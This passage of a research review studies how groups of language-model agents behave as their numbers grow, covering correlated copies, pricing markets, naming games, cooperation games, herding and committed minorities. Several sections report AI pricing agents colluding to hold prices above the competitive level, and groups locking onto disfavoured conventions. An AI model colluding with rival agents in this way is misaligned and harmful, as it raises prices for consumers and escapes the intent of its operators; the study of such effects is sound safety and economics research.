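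Copies with identical prompts differ only through random sampling. At temperature zero there is no sampling, so even a thousand such copies act as one. They can remain identical while competing in a market, because sellers that charge the same price for equally attractive goods sell the same amount, and so their next prompts also match. No copy ever undercuts another, so each has data only on what happens when all prices move together, and the monopoly price appears best. A small difference between the prompts, such as the seller's name, could be enough to make the copies act differently.

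### The effective number of copies

Let each of N copies make a choice with variance σ², and let every pair of choices have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

The average of M independent copies would have variance σ²/M. The two are equal when

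M = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

This is the effective number of independent copies. It equals N when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. For any ρ above zero, it approaches 1/ρ as copies are added:

| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Upper limit | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.1, fifty copies count as about 8.5 independent individuals, and no number of copies counts as more than 10. The behaviour of a large group can therefore vary as much as that of a small one. If each of 10,000 copies with the same correlation chooses the high price half the time, the share choosing it has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points if the copies chose independently.

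Correlation between the copies' choices could remove a critical size altogether. Suppose that a group of independent copies would lose its two peaks at 50 agents. If all the copies choose at once, and a new shared influence each round gives their choices a correlation of 0.1, the noise in a group of any size is at least as strong as in a group of ten independent copies. The two peaks then survive at every size. A correlation of 0.02 would be enough, since 1/0.02 is 50. This assumes that the correlation stays the same as the group nears agreement, so that the noise still fades there. A shared shock that affected a unanimous group just as strongly would blur the two states instead.

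The effective number describes the spread of the average but is a poor guide to how often all the copies move together. Suppose that in one round in ten, on average, a shared event makes every copy follow the same coin toss, and in the other rounds each copy tosses its own coin. The correlation between any two copies is then 0.1. A hundred copies, or a million, are unanimous in 10% of rounds. Ten independent agents have about the same spread but are unanimous in only 0.2% of rounds.

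Acting identically can also help sellers collude. Five sellers who each had a separate 1% chance of a mistake per round kept a high price for about 20 rounds on average. If they always made the same mistake together, the high price would last about 100 rounds on average, and no seller would undercut the others.

### How correlated are real copies?

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge whether an answer matched a reference answer, ten times per question at a temperature of 0.7. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model's repeated judgments had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 with one another, so ten judgments gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

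Yet *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* states that independent samples from a model have zero correlation by construction. Both claims can be right, as Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) show in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions about quantities that can only be roughly estimated. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which made thirty copies equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. But when they compared each answer with the model's average for that question and run, the correlation between copies was between −0.01 and 0.03. The copies were sampling independently around the same wrong answer. Averaging thirty of them typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

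The figure for a fixed question is usually the relevant one for a critical size, because small-number theory describes how chance affects a group in a given state. By that measure, copies queried separately at ordinary sampling temperatures count as separate individuals. The higher figures matter when all the copies read something that keeps changing.

Replacing copies with different models reduces the correlation but doesn't eliminate it. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.591 between answers from different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about the relation between two sentences to nine models from seven families, all at temperature zero. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges, and a larger panel with the same correlation could never count as more than 2.6. All nine were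 wrong on the same 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models of the same family and other models, so the benefit of switching developers is uncertain.

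Sometimes only part of a group shares an input. In Itkin's simulated societies, each community misread an economic signal in its own way. For household spending decisions, the error of the mean-field prediction shrank as 1/√B, where B is the number of communities, so going from 5 communities to 80 would cut the error to a quarter. When each household misread the signal separately, the error shrank as 1/√N. For AI sellers, a community might correspond to all the copies that use the same data feed.

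For decisions about whether to work, however, the error stopped shrinking at 0.018 even when households misread the signal separately. The response was strongly curved, so a misreading in one direction changed behaviour more than an equal misreading in the other, and independent errors biased the average. Itkin repeated the tests with 13 sets of answers from models by five developers. The predictions for fully shared and community signals held in 12 of the sets, but whether private errors averaged out depended on the model.

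Correlation between agents' choices is harder to interpret once the agents are interacting, because copying each other's choices also produces it. In the ant model with 200 agents and a critical size of 50, the share holding one option varied as much as it would among about nine independent agents, even though chance affected each agent separately. Putting nine into the formula for the critical size would count the copying twice, because the formula already includes it.

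The same problem arises when language models discuss their answers. In one test from *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, thirty agents solved arithmetic word problems. When each agent revised its answer alone, the variety of their answers was equivalent to that of about six agents. When they read one another's answers first, it fell to the equivalent of 1.8. The drop shows that the agents influenced one another, not that their random draws were linked.

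### Rivals that use the same model

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) shows how correlation could lead to collusion between two sellers that take their prices from the same language model. In each round, the model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, which the sellers cannot see. Each seller separately receives a recommendation that matches the mode with a fixed probability, called the output fidelity. If the fidelity is 0.9 and the two modes are equally common, the two sellers' recommendations have a correlation of 0.64, as in the demand example.

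Each seller earns 2r if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one, where r is between 1 and 2. If their prices differ, the low-priced seller earns 2 + r and the other earns r. The provider retrains the model from time to time, and each time the recommendation with the higher average earnings becomes more common.

Let h be the chance that a seller's rival charges the high price when the seller itself does, and l the chance that the rival does so when the seller charges the low price. The high price earns r(1 + h) on average, and the low price earns 2 + rl. The high price therefore does better when r(1 + h − l) is greater than 2. In this model, h − l is exactly the correlation between the two sellers' choices, so the condition becomes

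ρ > (2 − r)/r

If r is 1.5, retraining can push sellers towards the high price only when their correlation exceeds one third, because sufficiently correlated sellers rarely charge that price alone. Retraining always pushes independent sellers towards the low price. The market therefore has a critical correlation, even though the number of sellers never changes.

Cao and Hu state the same threshold in terms of fidelity, which must exceed 0.79 when r is 1.5. Above it, the market has two stable outcomes. With a fidelity of 0.9, a model that starts in the high-price mode more than 8% of the time ends up in it 92% of the time, while one that starts below 8% ends up in the low-price mode all the time. Lowering the temperature raises the fidelity, so firms that lower it for consistency could make collusion possible. When there is little data between retrainings, a chance run of unusual profits can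 also move the model from one outcome's range into the other's.

Cao and Hu's result depends on sellers following the advice, but a seller told to charge the high price would earn more that round by ignoring it. It is also unclear where the shared mode comes from. Cao and Hu attribute it to the model's weights, but these are the same for every query, so they set the probability of a high price and cannot make two separate draws match. A mode that changes between rounds would have to come from something in both prompts, or from a service that makes one draw and sends the result to both sellers. In a revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu conclude that using different providers, adding noise to recommendations or following them less often all push prices towards the competitive level.

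In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) also find in a theoretical model that consumers do worse when rivals' algorithms make more correlated predictions. According to Fisher (2025), most lawsuits over algorithmic collusion concern rivals that share a pricing program. Those programs collect information from all the rivals and set the pricing rules, so they link sellers more closely than separate copies of a language model would.

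Keppo and colleagues tested like and unlike pairs of sellers directly. Their results, as a percentage above the competitive price, were:

| Pair of sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical patient copies | 22% |
| Two sizes of one model family (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| Same model, one patient and one caring only about the current round | 10% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
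| Same model, one with less access to market data | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |

Pairing a language model with a Q-learner nearly eliminated the high price. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learners cannot interpret a language model's attempts to cooperate through its prices, so this result doesn't show that identical copies collude because their choices are correlated. Two models of different sizes, with different weights, colluded almost as much as identical copies, although they took much longer to settle. The smaller model followed the larger one. Two copies with the same weights colluded far less when they had different goals or data.

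Lee found that mixing models from different developers in four-seller markets did not reduce collusion overall. Collusion was higher in mixed markets that included Gemini than in single-model markets of the same models, and lower in those that included Claude. Only markets with four different models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The sellers' pricing habits seem to matter more than whether their weights are identical.

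### How independent learners fall into step

Sellers can also become correlated as they learn, even if they make their random draws separately. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling. It occurs in simple Q-learning programs because they learn about a price only by charging it.

In Cao and Hu's market with r = 1.5, sellers earn 3 each if both charge the high price and 2 each if both charge the low one, while a seller that undercuts the other earns 3.5. Suppose that two programs each start with an estimate of 2.5 for the high price and 3 for the low price, and move an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new profit. Both choose the low price, which has the higher estimate, and earn 2. After seven rounds, both estimates for the low price have fallen just below 2.5, so both programs switch to the high price at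 the same time. They now earn 3, which raises their estimates for the high price, so they keep choosing it. Because they have had the same profits, both make the same error of valuing the low price at just below 2.5, even though undercutting would earn 3.5.

A program can learn that undercutting pays only by trying it. If it tries the low price once every hundred rounds, it needs about seven trials, or 700 rounds, to learn this. It then keeps undercutting until its rival stops charging the high price too. In the simulations in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026), Q-learners alternated between joint cooperation and joint competition in this way. Cooperation weakened when one program experimented more than the other, because that program discovered sooner that undercutting paid. Banchio and Mantegazza showed that coupling disappears if the programs learn about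 every action at the same rate, including actions they did not take.

Bichler and colleagues' tests of standard learning programs suggest that identical rules are not enough to keep prices high. Exp3, which draws its prices at random, ended near the competitive price even against its own copy. UCB, which chooses prices by a formula, kept them 93% of the way from cost to the maximum against its own copy, but 25% against PPO, a different learning program. Bichler and colleagues do not test the cause, but two copies of UCB that earn the same profits would probably keep choosing the same price, so neither would learn what it could earn by undercutting the other.

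The number of sellers matters less when their random draws are identical. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that any number of Q-learners can become locked into a high price if they stop experimenting before learning that undercutting is profitable. They can become locked into the competitive price in the same way. Independent sellers start on the same price only by chance. If each picks one of ten prices at random, the chance that all of them pick a particular high price is 1 in 100 for two sellers and 1 in 100,000 for five. With identical random draws, it would be 1 in 10 for any number of sellers.

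Language-model agents do not keep tables of estimates, and their weights usually stay fixed while they compete, so these results do not apply to them directly. A similar error could still arise if several copies read the same price history and it contained no undercutting.

### Separate histories and prompts

Copies of a model rarely have identical inputs for long. In many pricing experiments, each agent writes a plan that it reads in the next round, so a single random difference can affect a copy's later choices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that changing seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions substantially changed how far prices rose above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues found that the history an agent sees and the form of its answer can determine whether prices rise at all. Copies of one model can therefore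 behave less alike than two different models with the same prompt.

But copies that behave differently may still not vary independently. One copy may charge 1.60 on average and another 1.90, yet both may raise their prices in response to the same news. A fixed difference between their prompts changes their average prices but can leave the correlation between those prices unchanged. Rivals also see one another's prices, so their histories always overlap. If all the copies rely on one provider, that provider can change every copy's behaviour on the same day by replacing the model, however many copies there are and however much their prompts differ.

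## What experiments with different group sizes show

The four views differ on how behaviour should change as a group grows. For example, the change should be abrupt among sellers of identical goods but gradual in the ant model. The pricing experiments with two to five copies could not settle this, but researchers have run other games with groups of 2 to 100,000 agents.

### What would count as a jump

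Chance makes any abrupt change in a finite group look more gradual, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of a jump. One sign is a distribution of outcomes with two peaks, since near the jump some groups would still show the old behaviour and others the new one, with few in between. Two peaks are little evidence of a jump in a game that ends only when everyone agrees, because every finished run then has one of two results, whatever the size of the group.

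Another sign is a change that gets sharper at a predictable rate as the group grows. Suppose each agent independently votes for A with probability p, and the majority decides. When p is 0.55, A wins in 63% of groups of 11, 84% of groups of 101 and 99.9% of groups of 1,001. The larger the group, the narrower the range of p around 0.5 in which the result is uncertain, and in an infinite group the winner switches abruptly at 0.5. But this jump occurs as p changes. If p stays at 0.55, A's chance of winning rises smoothly as the group grows, and no single extra voter makes much difference.

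In the ant model, the transition is no sharper when the critical size is larger. The distribution depends almost entirely on the ratio of colony size to critical size, so going from two clear peaks to one clear peak takes roughly a fourfold increase in colony size, whether the critical size is 50 or a million.

Dependence on the starting state is also evidence of a jump. If groups under identical conditions stay in the different states they started in, at least two states must be stable. A researcher can test this by slowly changing the conditions and then changing them back.

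Groups of language-model agents can meet some of these criteria. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) had 30 agents decide whether to believe a forecast of the next day's temperature. As the forecast became less plausible, groups switched from almost complete belief to very little. Near the switch, runs with the same setup ended at one extreme or the other. In a separate test, the researchers added permanent believers until the whole group accepted the forecast. When the researchers then removed this pressure, the group still believed the forecast.

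Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, offered 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 a bonus for choosing one position and a competing reward that peaked at another. When the bonus was larger than the peak reward, every group settled at the bonus position. When the peak reward was clearly larger, groups settled at or near its peak. When the two were similar, the position a group chose depended on chance.

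Both experiments kept the group size fixed. They show that groups of 20 or 30 agents can switch behaviour abruptly when incentives or information change, but they can't show whether adding an agent would have the same effect.

### The naming game from two agents upwards

Flint and colleagues varied the group size in their naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "short" or "tall". Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers up to five of its latest interactions, including both words and the points. The prompt asks the model to advise a player who wants as many points as possible, and does not mention a larger group.

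Calling a language model for every choice would have been too expensive in groups of thousands, so Flint and colleagues extracted the model's probability of choosing each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories, at a temperature of 0.5. They then simulated agents that drew words with these probabilities. They also ran the game with live model calls in three cases, and the results closely matched.

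The experiments covered four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and eleven pairs of words, usually with 1,000 runs for each group size. In almost every case, the group agreed on one word. As groups grew, they agreed on the same word more often, until they did so in every run. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the proportion of runs ending in "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% across four increasing group sizes.

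The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". This size depends on the pair of words as well as the model, so even copies of one model have no single critical number.

Group size could also change which word was more likely to win. A single Llama agent with no memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually agreed on "gay". This reversal was not necessarily abrupt, because a proportion that rises smoothly with group size can also cross 50%.

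Small groups are less predictable because a few early choices quickly fill everyone's memory. Each agent takes part in two interactions per round on average, so its five-interaction memory is full after two or three rounds. By then, one word can dominate every memory in a group of four by chance. In a group of thousands, the early choices average out, and the group follows the mean-field prediction, which tracks the share of agents with each possible memory.

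### Why there is no special size at which the winner becomes certain

A simple calculation shows how certainty can develop gradually. Suppose that one word wins if its early share of choices is above some tipping point. Let the expected share be a distance d above that point, with a random variation of s/√N, as for ordinary sampling noise. The chance that the favoured word wins is then

Φ(d√N/s)

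where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its average. This chance rises smoothly towards 1. The margin d stays the same, while the random variation around it shrinks.

Later simulations fit this pattern well. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same extracted probabilities for groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In one setting, GPT-4o agents chose between "he" and "she", and each could interact with only four others. "He" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents. Putting that figure into the formula gives 96% for 10,000 agents and almost 100% for 100,000. The measured figures were 95% and 100%.

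The apparent threshold therefore depends partly on how many runs the researchers do. If they call the outcome certain when one word wins all 1,000 runs, the group must be large enough to give that word about a 99.9% chance of winning each run. With 100 runs, about 99% would be enough, and by this formula the threshold would be a little over half as large. Thresholds also vary much more than the margin d, since halving d makes the threshold four times as large.

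*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) reports the same gradual change in another naming game. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents sometimes agreed on "Dog" and sometimes on "Cat", while groups of 800 consistently agreed on "Cat". In Tanaka's theory, chance matters more when agents change their beliefs strongly after each message and less when each message carries more information, so a group could become more predictable without gaining members.

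These results suggest that safety tests on small groups can fail to predict how larger groups behave. If tests with eight agents produce two different outcomes, a deployment with hundreds may almost always produce one of them, possibly the one that was less common in the tests. The outcome can also depend on which agents interact. When every agent could interact with every other, "she" won 95% of Passaro and colleagues' runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with larger groups, the opposite of the result when each agent had four partners. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement.

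The time needed to agree also grows without an obvious threshold. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a different version of the game with live model calls and 50 to 150 agents. In the classic game without language models, the number of interactions needed grows roughly as N^1.5 for N agents, so tripling the group multiplies it by about five. With language models, the exponent varied with the temperature and the model, but the range of group sizes was too small to measure it precisely. A fixed time limit would make this gradual slowdown look like a critical size, as the 1,000-round limit may have done for five pricing copies.

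Their results also show that less random agents do not always agree more easily. With one model, phi3, groups of 150 agents had not agreed after 175,000 interactions at a temperature of 0.05, but agreed sooner at higher temperatures. At the low temperature, agents accumulated long lists of possible names and often failed to discard them after a match.

### Small groups that agree when the equations say they should not

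*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that in the naming game, a small group that settles on a different word from a large one hasn't necessarily created a new collective state. Both words can be stable equilibria of the mean-field equations, even if large groups starting from the same conditions only ever reach one of them.

To identify stable states, Flint and colleagues calculated what would happen if an infinite group all agreed on one word and a tiny share of agents then had different memories. If that share shrinks, the agreed state is stable. If it grows, the state is unstable. Three cases show how different the explanations for a size effect can be:

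| Model and words | Stable agreed states | Small groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "White" and "African" | Both | Agree on either word | Agree on "African" |
| Llama, "straight" and "gay" | Only "gay" | Usually agree on "straight" below six agents | Agree on "gay" |
| Llama, "less" and "more" | Neither | Agree on one word | Increasingly fail to agree |

The GPT-4o result differs from the chemical effect because the equations already include both outcomes, and chance only determines which one a small group reaches. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, both agreed states were stable for every word pair, so this explanation covers all the results for those two models.

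The two Llama cases are much closer to it. When everyone agrees on "straight", the calculation gives small deviations a growth rate of 0.255, with time measured in interactions per agent, so they double after each agent has had about 2.7 interactions. Small groups still settled on this word. One likely reason is that once every memory in a small group contains only "straight", there may be no deviations left to grow.

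The resemblance to the ants is closest for "less" and "more". The equations predict a lasting mixture of the two words, but small groups became unanimous, and agreement became rarer as the groups grew. Passaro and colleagues found that, for one of Llama's two word pairs of this kind, agreement could return in a large group if each agent had only a few partners and kept the same ones over time. A large group whose agents have few partners can therefore sometimes behave like a small group.

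It is unclear whether noise alone could produce these agreed states, because Flint and colleagues did not run the test that helped to explain the chemical effect, which is to replace the whole numbers with a continuous quantity. It is also unclear how long the states would last, because the simulation stopped once at least 98% of the latest 3N interactions had succeeded. In a group of four, this requires twelve successes in a row, which can happen within three rounds.

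The analysis treats full agreement as permanent, which is true only if agents never choose the other word when their memories contain just one. If an agent did so once in 10,000 choices, a group of four would make eight choices per round, and the first dissent would come after about 1,250 rounds on average. Until someone continues the runs after agreement, we won't know whether small Llama groups would switch back and forth, as ants do, or stay on one word.

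### Cooperation in groups of four and 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied games in which an individual can gain at the group's expense. This is also possible in pricing, but not in the naming game. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies that were Collective, favouring the group, or Selfish, favouring the player. Each model then turned its strategies into code, which played the games without further model calls.

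The three games each lasted 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, players keep one unit or contribute it. Contributions double in value, and all players share the result equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the players contribute. Players who don't contribute also keep one unit.
- In the shared resource game, players harvest a stock that can recover from light use but not from complete depletion.

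Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. Users played in randomly formed groups of four or 64, then compared their earnings with another user's. The more that user had earned in comparison, the more likely they were to copy its model and attitude. After 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes, the averages across 100 runs were:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
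|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is 0% at the lowest total earnings the game allows and 100% at the highest. Selfish strategies dominated all three games in groups of 64, but in groups of four, a substantial share of Collective users remained in two of the games.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups helped because their mix of users varied more by chance. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four will contain only Collective users, compared with about one in 10¹⁹ groups of 64. Users in an all-Collective group can earn so much that others start copying them.

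A simplified public goods game illustrates this. Suppose that Selfish players never contribute, while Collective players contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else contributed in the previous round. Gemini's Collective strategies were closest to this rule. In an all-Collective group, each player earns 40 units over 20 rounds. In a mixed group, cooperation ends after one round, and each Selfish player earns one unit more than each Collective player.

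If half the users are Collective and groups have four members, Collective users earn 22.6 units on average and Selfish users 20.8. Selfish users earn more than Collective users in every mixed group, but the all-Collective groups earn enough to raise the Collective average above the Selfish one. When groups have 64 members, all-Collective groups almost never form, so Selfish users earn more on average, at 21.0 units against 20.0.

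This example has a sharp threshold. When half the users are Collective, they earn more on average than the others in groups of up to five, and less in groups of six or more. Going from five to six players per group would therefore reverse which way users switch. But the threshold depends on the starting mix. In groups of four, Collective users earn more once they make up about 30% of the population, compared with 95% in groups of 64.

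If Collective players always contributed, Selfish players would earn more on average in any group of more than two, and chance differences between groups would not be enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperation survives in the example because Collective players respond to one another and withdraw when someone doesn't contribute.

Incentives also changed with group size in these experiments. A player who contributes one unit to the public good gets half a unit back in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Some of the fall in cooperation could therefore have come from players losing more on each unit they contributed. Reading errors are an unlikely cause, because the strategies were computer code and received the exact number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

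Willis and colleagues tested this evolution at only two group sizes, so the results cannot show whether cooperation would fall suddenly or steadily between them. They tested fixed mixtures of strategies at four sizes, from 4 to 256, and again larger groups often did worse. In the shared resource game, Gemini's strategies did well at every mixture in groups of four, but achieved only half the possible welfare in groups of 64, even when all of them were Collective.

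### Agreement from shared bias

Copies can agree without influencing one another very much. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a small open-weight model on square grids of 100 to 1,225 agents. Each agent saw whether its four neighbours were in state "yes" or "no" and chose its own state. From these choices, De Nobili estimated two quantities: a bias h towards one answer, and the neighbours' influence J. If k is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours, the probability of choosing the favoured answer, here "yes", is

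1/(1 + e^(−2(h + Jk)))

Shared bias (h) was much stronger than mutual influence (J) in all three models. Llama 3.1 8B responded most clearly to its neighbours, with J about 0.35 and h about 2.8 at the lowest temperature. By this formula, an agent whose four neighbours all said "no" would still choose "yes" 94% of the time. Most members of such a group would give the same answer alone, even though the group looks united. The group has no second state, so there is no critical size at which one would disappear.

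Agreement in most of these groups weakened gradually as the temperature rose. De Nobili tested for a true phase transition by measuring how the largest fluctuations grew with the width of the grid. In a standard model of magnets, a measure of these fluctuations grows as the width to the power 1.75. The power was 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi-4-mini and 2.01 for Mistral 7B.

The exact match for Phi-4-mini was probably a coincidence, because its agents hardly responded to their neighbours. Its bias disappeared over a narrow range of temperatures, which made the change look like the one in a magnet. A change that sharpens at the expected rate is therefore weak evidence of a collective transition unless the agents also influence one another.

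These findings may not apply to larger models or neutral choices, because all three models had at most 8 billion parameters and "yes" and "no" are not equally attractive answers. De Marzo and colleagues reduced the effect of such preferences in their experiments and found that several larger models strongly tended to follow the majority. De Nobili also notes that rewording the prompt can greatly change the balance between bias and influence.

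### When agents choose one after another

Early luck can persist in a large group if its members do not all start together. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recommend songs from a list of 48 after reading some of the lyrics. The agents acted one at a time and could see how many recommendations each song had received. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight separate groups of 720 agents with the songs in random order, and eight more with the most recommended songs at the top.

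Identical groups of agents favoured different songs when the agents saw counts. Without counts, the results were almost the same each time. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than did its appeal to agents who saw no counts. This was true of 12 of the 13 models when the songs were in random order, and of all 13 when popular songs came first.

The other 690 agents were responding to the early choices, so they did not average them out. Suppose, for example, that two songs start with one recommendation each, and every new agent recommends one of them with a probability equal to its current share of recommendations. After ten agents or ten million, every possible division of the new recommendations between the two songs is equally likely, so adding agents never makes the winner predictable.

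Real agents also have their own preferences, which can correct an early mistake. In the human experiment that inspired this study, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups. The language models did not consistently correct early mistakes, although those with higher scores on a general capability index deviated less from their independent choices.

Hashemi and colleagues did not vary the number of agents, but their results show that the final number can be misleading, because the first 30 agents were effectively a small group whose choices continued to shape the larger one. Similarly, if copies join a market one at a time and base their prices on those of the sellers already there, the first few could matter more than the eventual number.

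## How few agents can overturn a group, and how long the change lasts

A few early agents can steer a group while it forms. A few committed agents, which keep to one option whatever the others do, can also overturn a choice the group has already settled on. The number of committed agents needed may depend on the group's size, partly because any share of the group must be a whole number of agents.

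Suppose that a committed minority wins over everyone else once it makes up at least a quarter of the group. The number needed is then a quarter of the group's size, rounded up:

| Group size | Committed agents needed | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% |

Adding a fifth agent to a group of four raises the number needed to overturn the group from one to two, so one extra copy can protect it from a single stubborn member. The sixth, seventh and eighth agents make no difference, and the ninth raises the number to three. In groups of more than a hundred, rounding adds less than one percentage point to the required share.

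The steps move if the threshold isn't a quarter. Experiments with people support a figure of about 25%. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes one in which computer programs joined ten groups of people, making up between 15% and 35% of each group, and kept using a new name for something. For the naming game without language models, *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) gives a theoretical threshold of about 10%, at which one committed agent would be enough in every group in the table. In a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, one seller that always undercuts the others is enough, whatever the size of the group.

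### Committed minorities among language models

Thresholds for language models vary widely. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* started with groups that had long agreed on one of two letters, Q or M, then made some agents stick to the other letter and looked for the smallest number that converted everyone. Groups of these models that chose freely from the start settled on M more often, so M was the stronger convention.

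| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, so their agreement on Q was never stable. At the other extreme, Llama 2 groups gave up M only when a majority of the agents, two thirds, were committed to Q. Below the threshold, groups ended up in a mixed state, with the committed agents still using their own letter.

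The researchers tested each model at only one group size, so the result for Claude could mean either that about a fifth of any group is enough or that five agents are enough in a group of any size.

Committed agents can also break up an agreement without persuading the other agents. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn hardly moved the average opinion of most groups, but the rate of consensus fell from 100% to 0% for a Llama model and from 91% to 70% for a Qwen model. Disrupting an agreement may therefore take fewer agents than replacing it. Disruption might be enough to end collusion, since sellers who can no longer agree on a high price may compete.

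### When a group stays with an option its members do not favour

After the committed agents leave, the group may return to its old choice or keep the new one. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* offers a way to predict which will happen. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political, in groups of 50. As in the earlier majority-force experiments, each agent saw everyone else's current opinion and had no memory. This time, the researchers measured the models' own preferences instead of averaging them out. The probability of picking the first opinion was close to

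P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here m is again the first opinion's lead, and β is the majority force. The bias, h, works like an extra lead for the opinion the model tends to choose. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split picks that opinion 69% of the time.

A group's lead stays constant, on average, when m = tanh(β(m + h)). If β is above 1 and the bias is small, this equation has two stable solutions, one of which is a majority for the opinion that the agents do not favour. As the bias grows, that solution moves closer to an unstable one. The two meet when the slope of the curve, β(1 − m²), equals 1, and then both disappear. The size of the lead at that point is √(1 − 1/β), and putting this back into the equation gives the largest bias at which a group can stay with the disfavoured opinion:

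h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.14 for β = 1.5, 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3. At β = 2, an agent facing an even split could therefore pick its preferred opinion up to 74% of the time, and a group of such agents could still remain on the other side. At β = 3, the figure is 93%.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within this limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested the prediction on 20 pairs per model, starting each group with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The calculated limit correctly separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the favoured one. Rewording the prompt kept the shape of the response curve but could move a pair across the limit.

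Changing the number of agents could also move a pair across it, because these models' biases tended to weaken in larger groups. If β is 2 and h falls from 0.3 in a small group to 0.2 in a large one, the disfavoured state exists only in the large group. This is the reverse of the ant model, in which adding ants removes states.

### Changes that last and changes that fade

The same researchers added committed agents to groups of 50 Gemma agents and later withdrew them. In one test, the two opinions were "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Gemma groups that started evenly split always settled on the first, but when 35 committed agents pushed a group towards the second, it stayed there after they left. In another test, 225 committed agents, more than four for every regular one, pushed a group away from renewable energy, but the group returned to it after they left.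 Gemma's bias towards renewable energy was too strong for the opposite majority to sustain itself.

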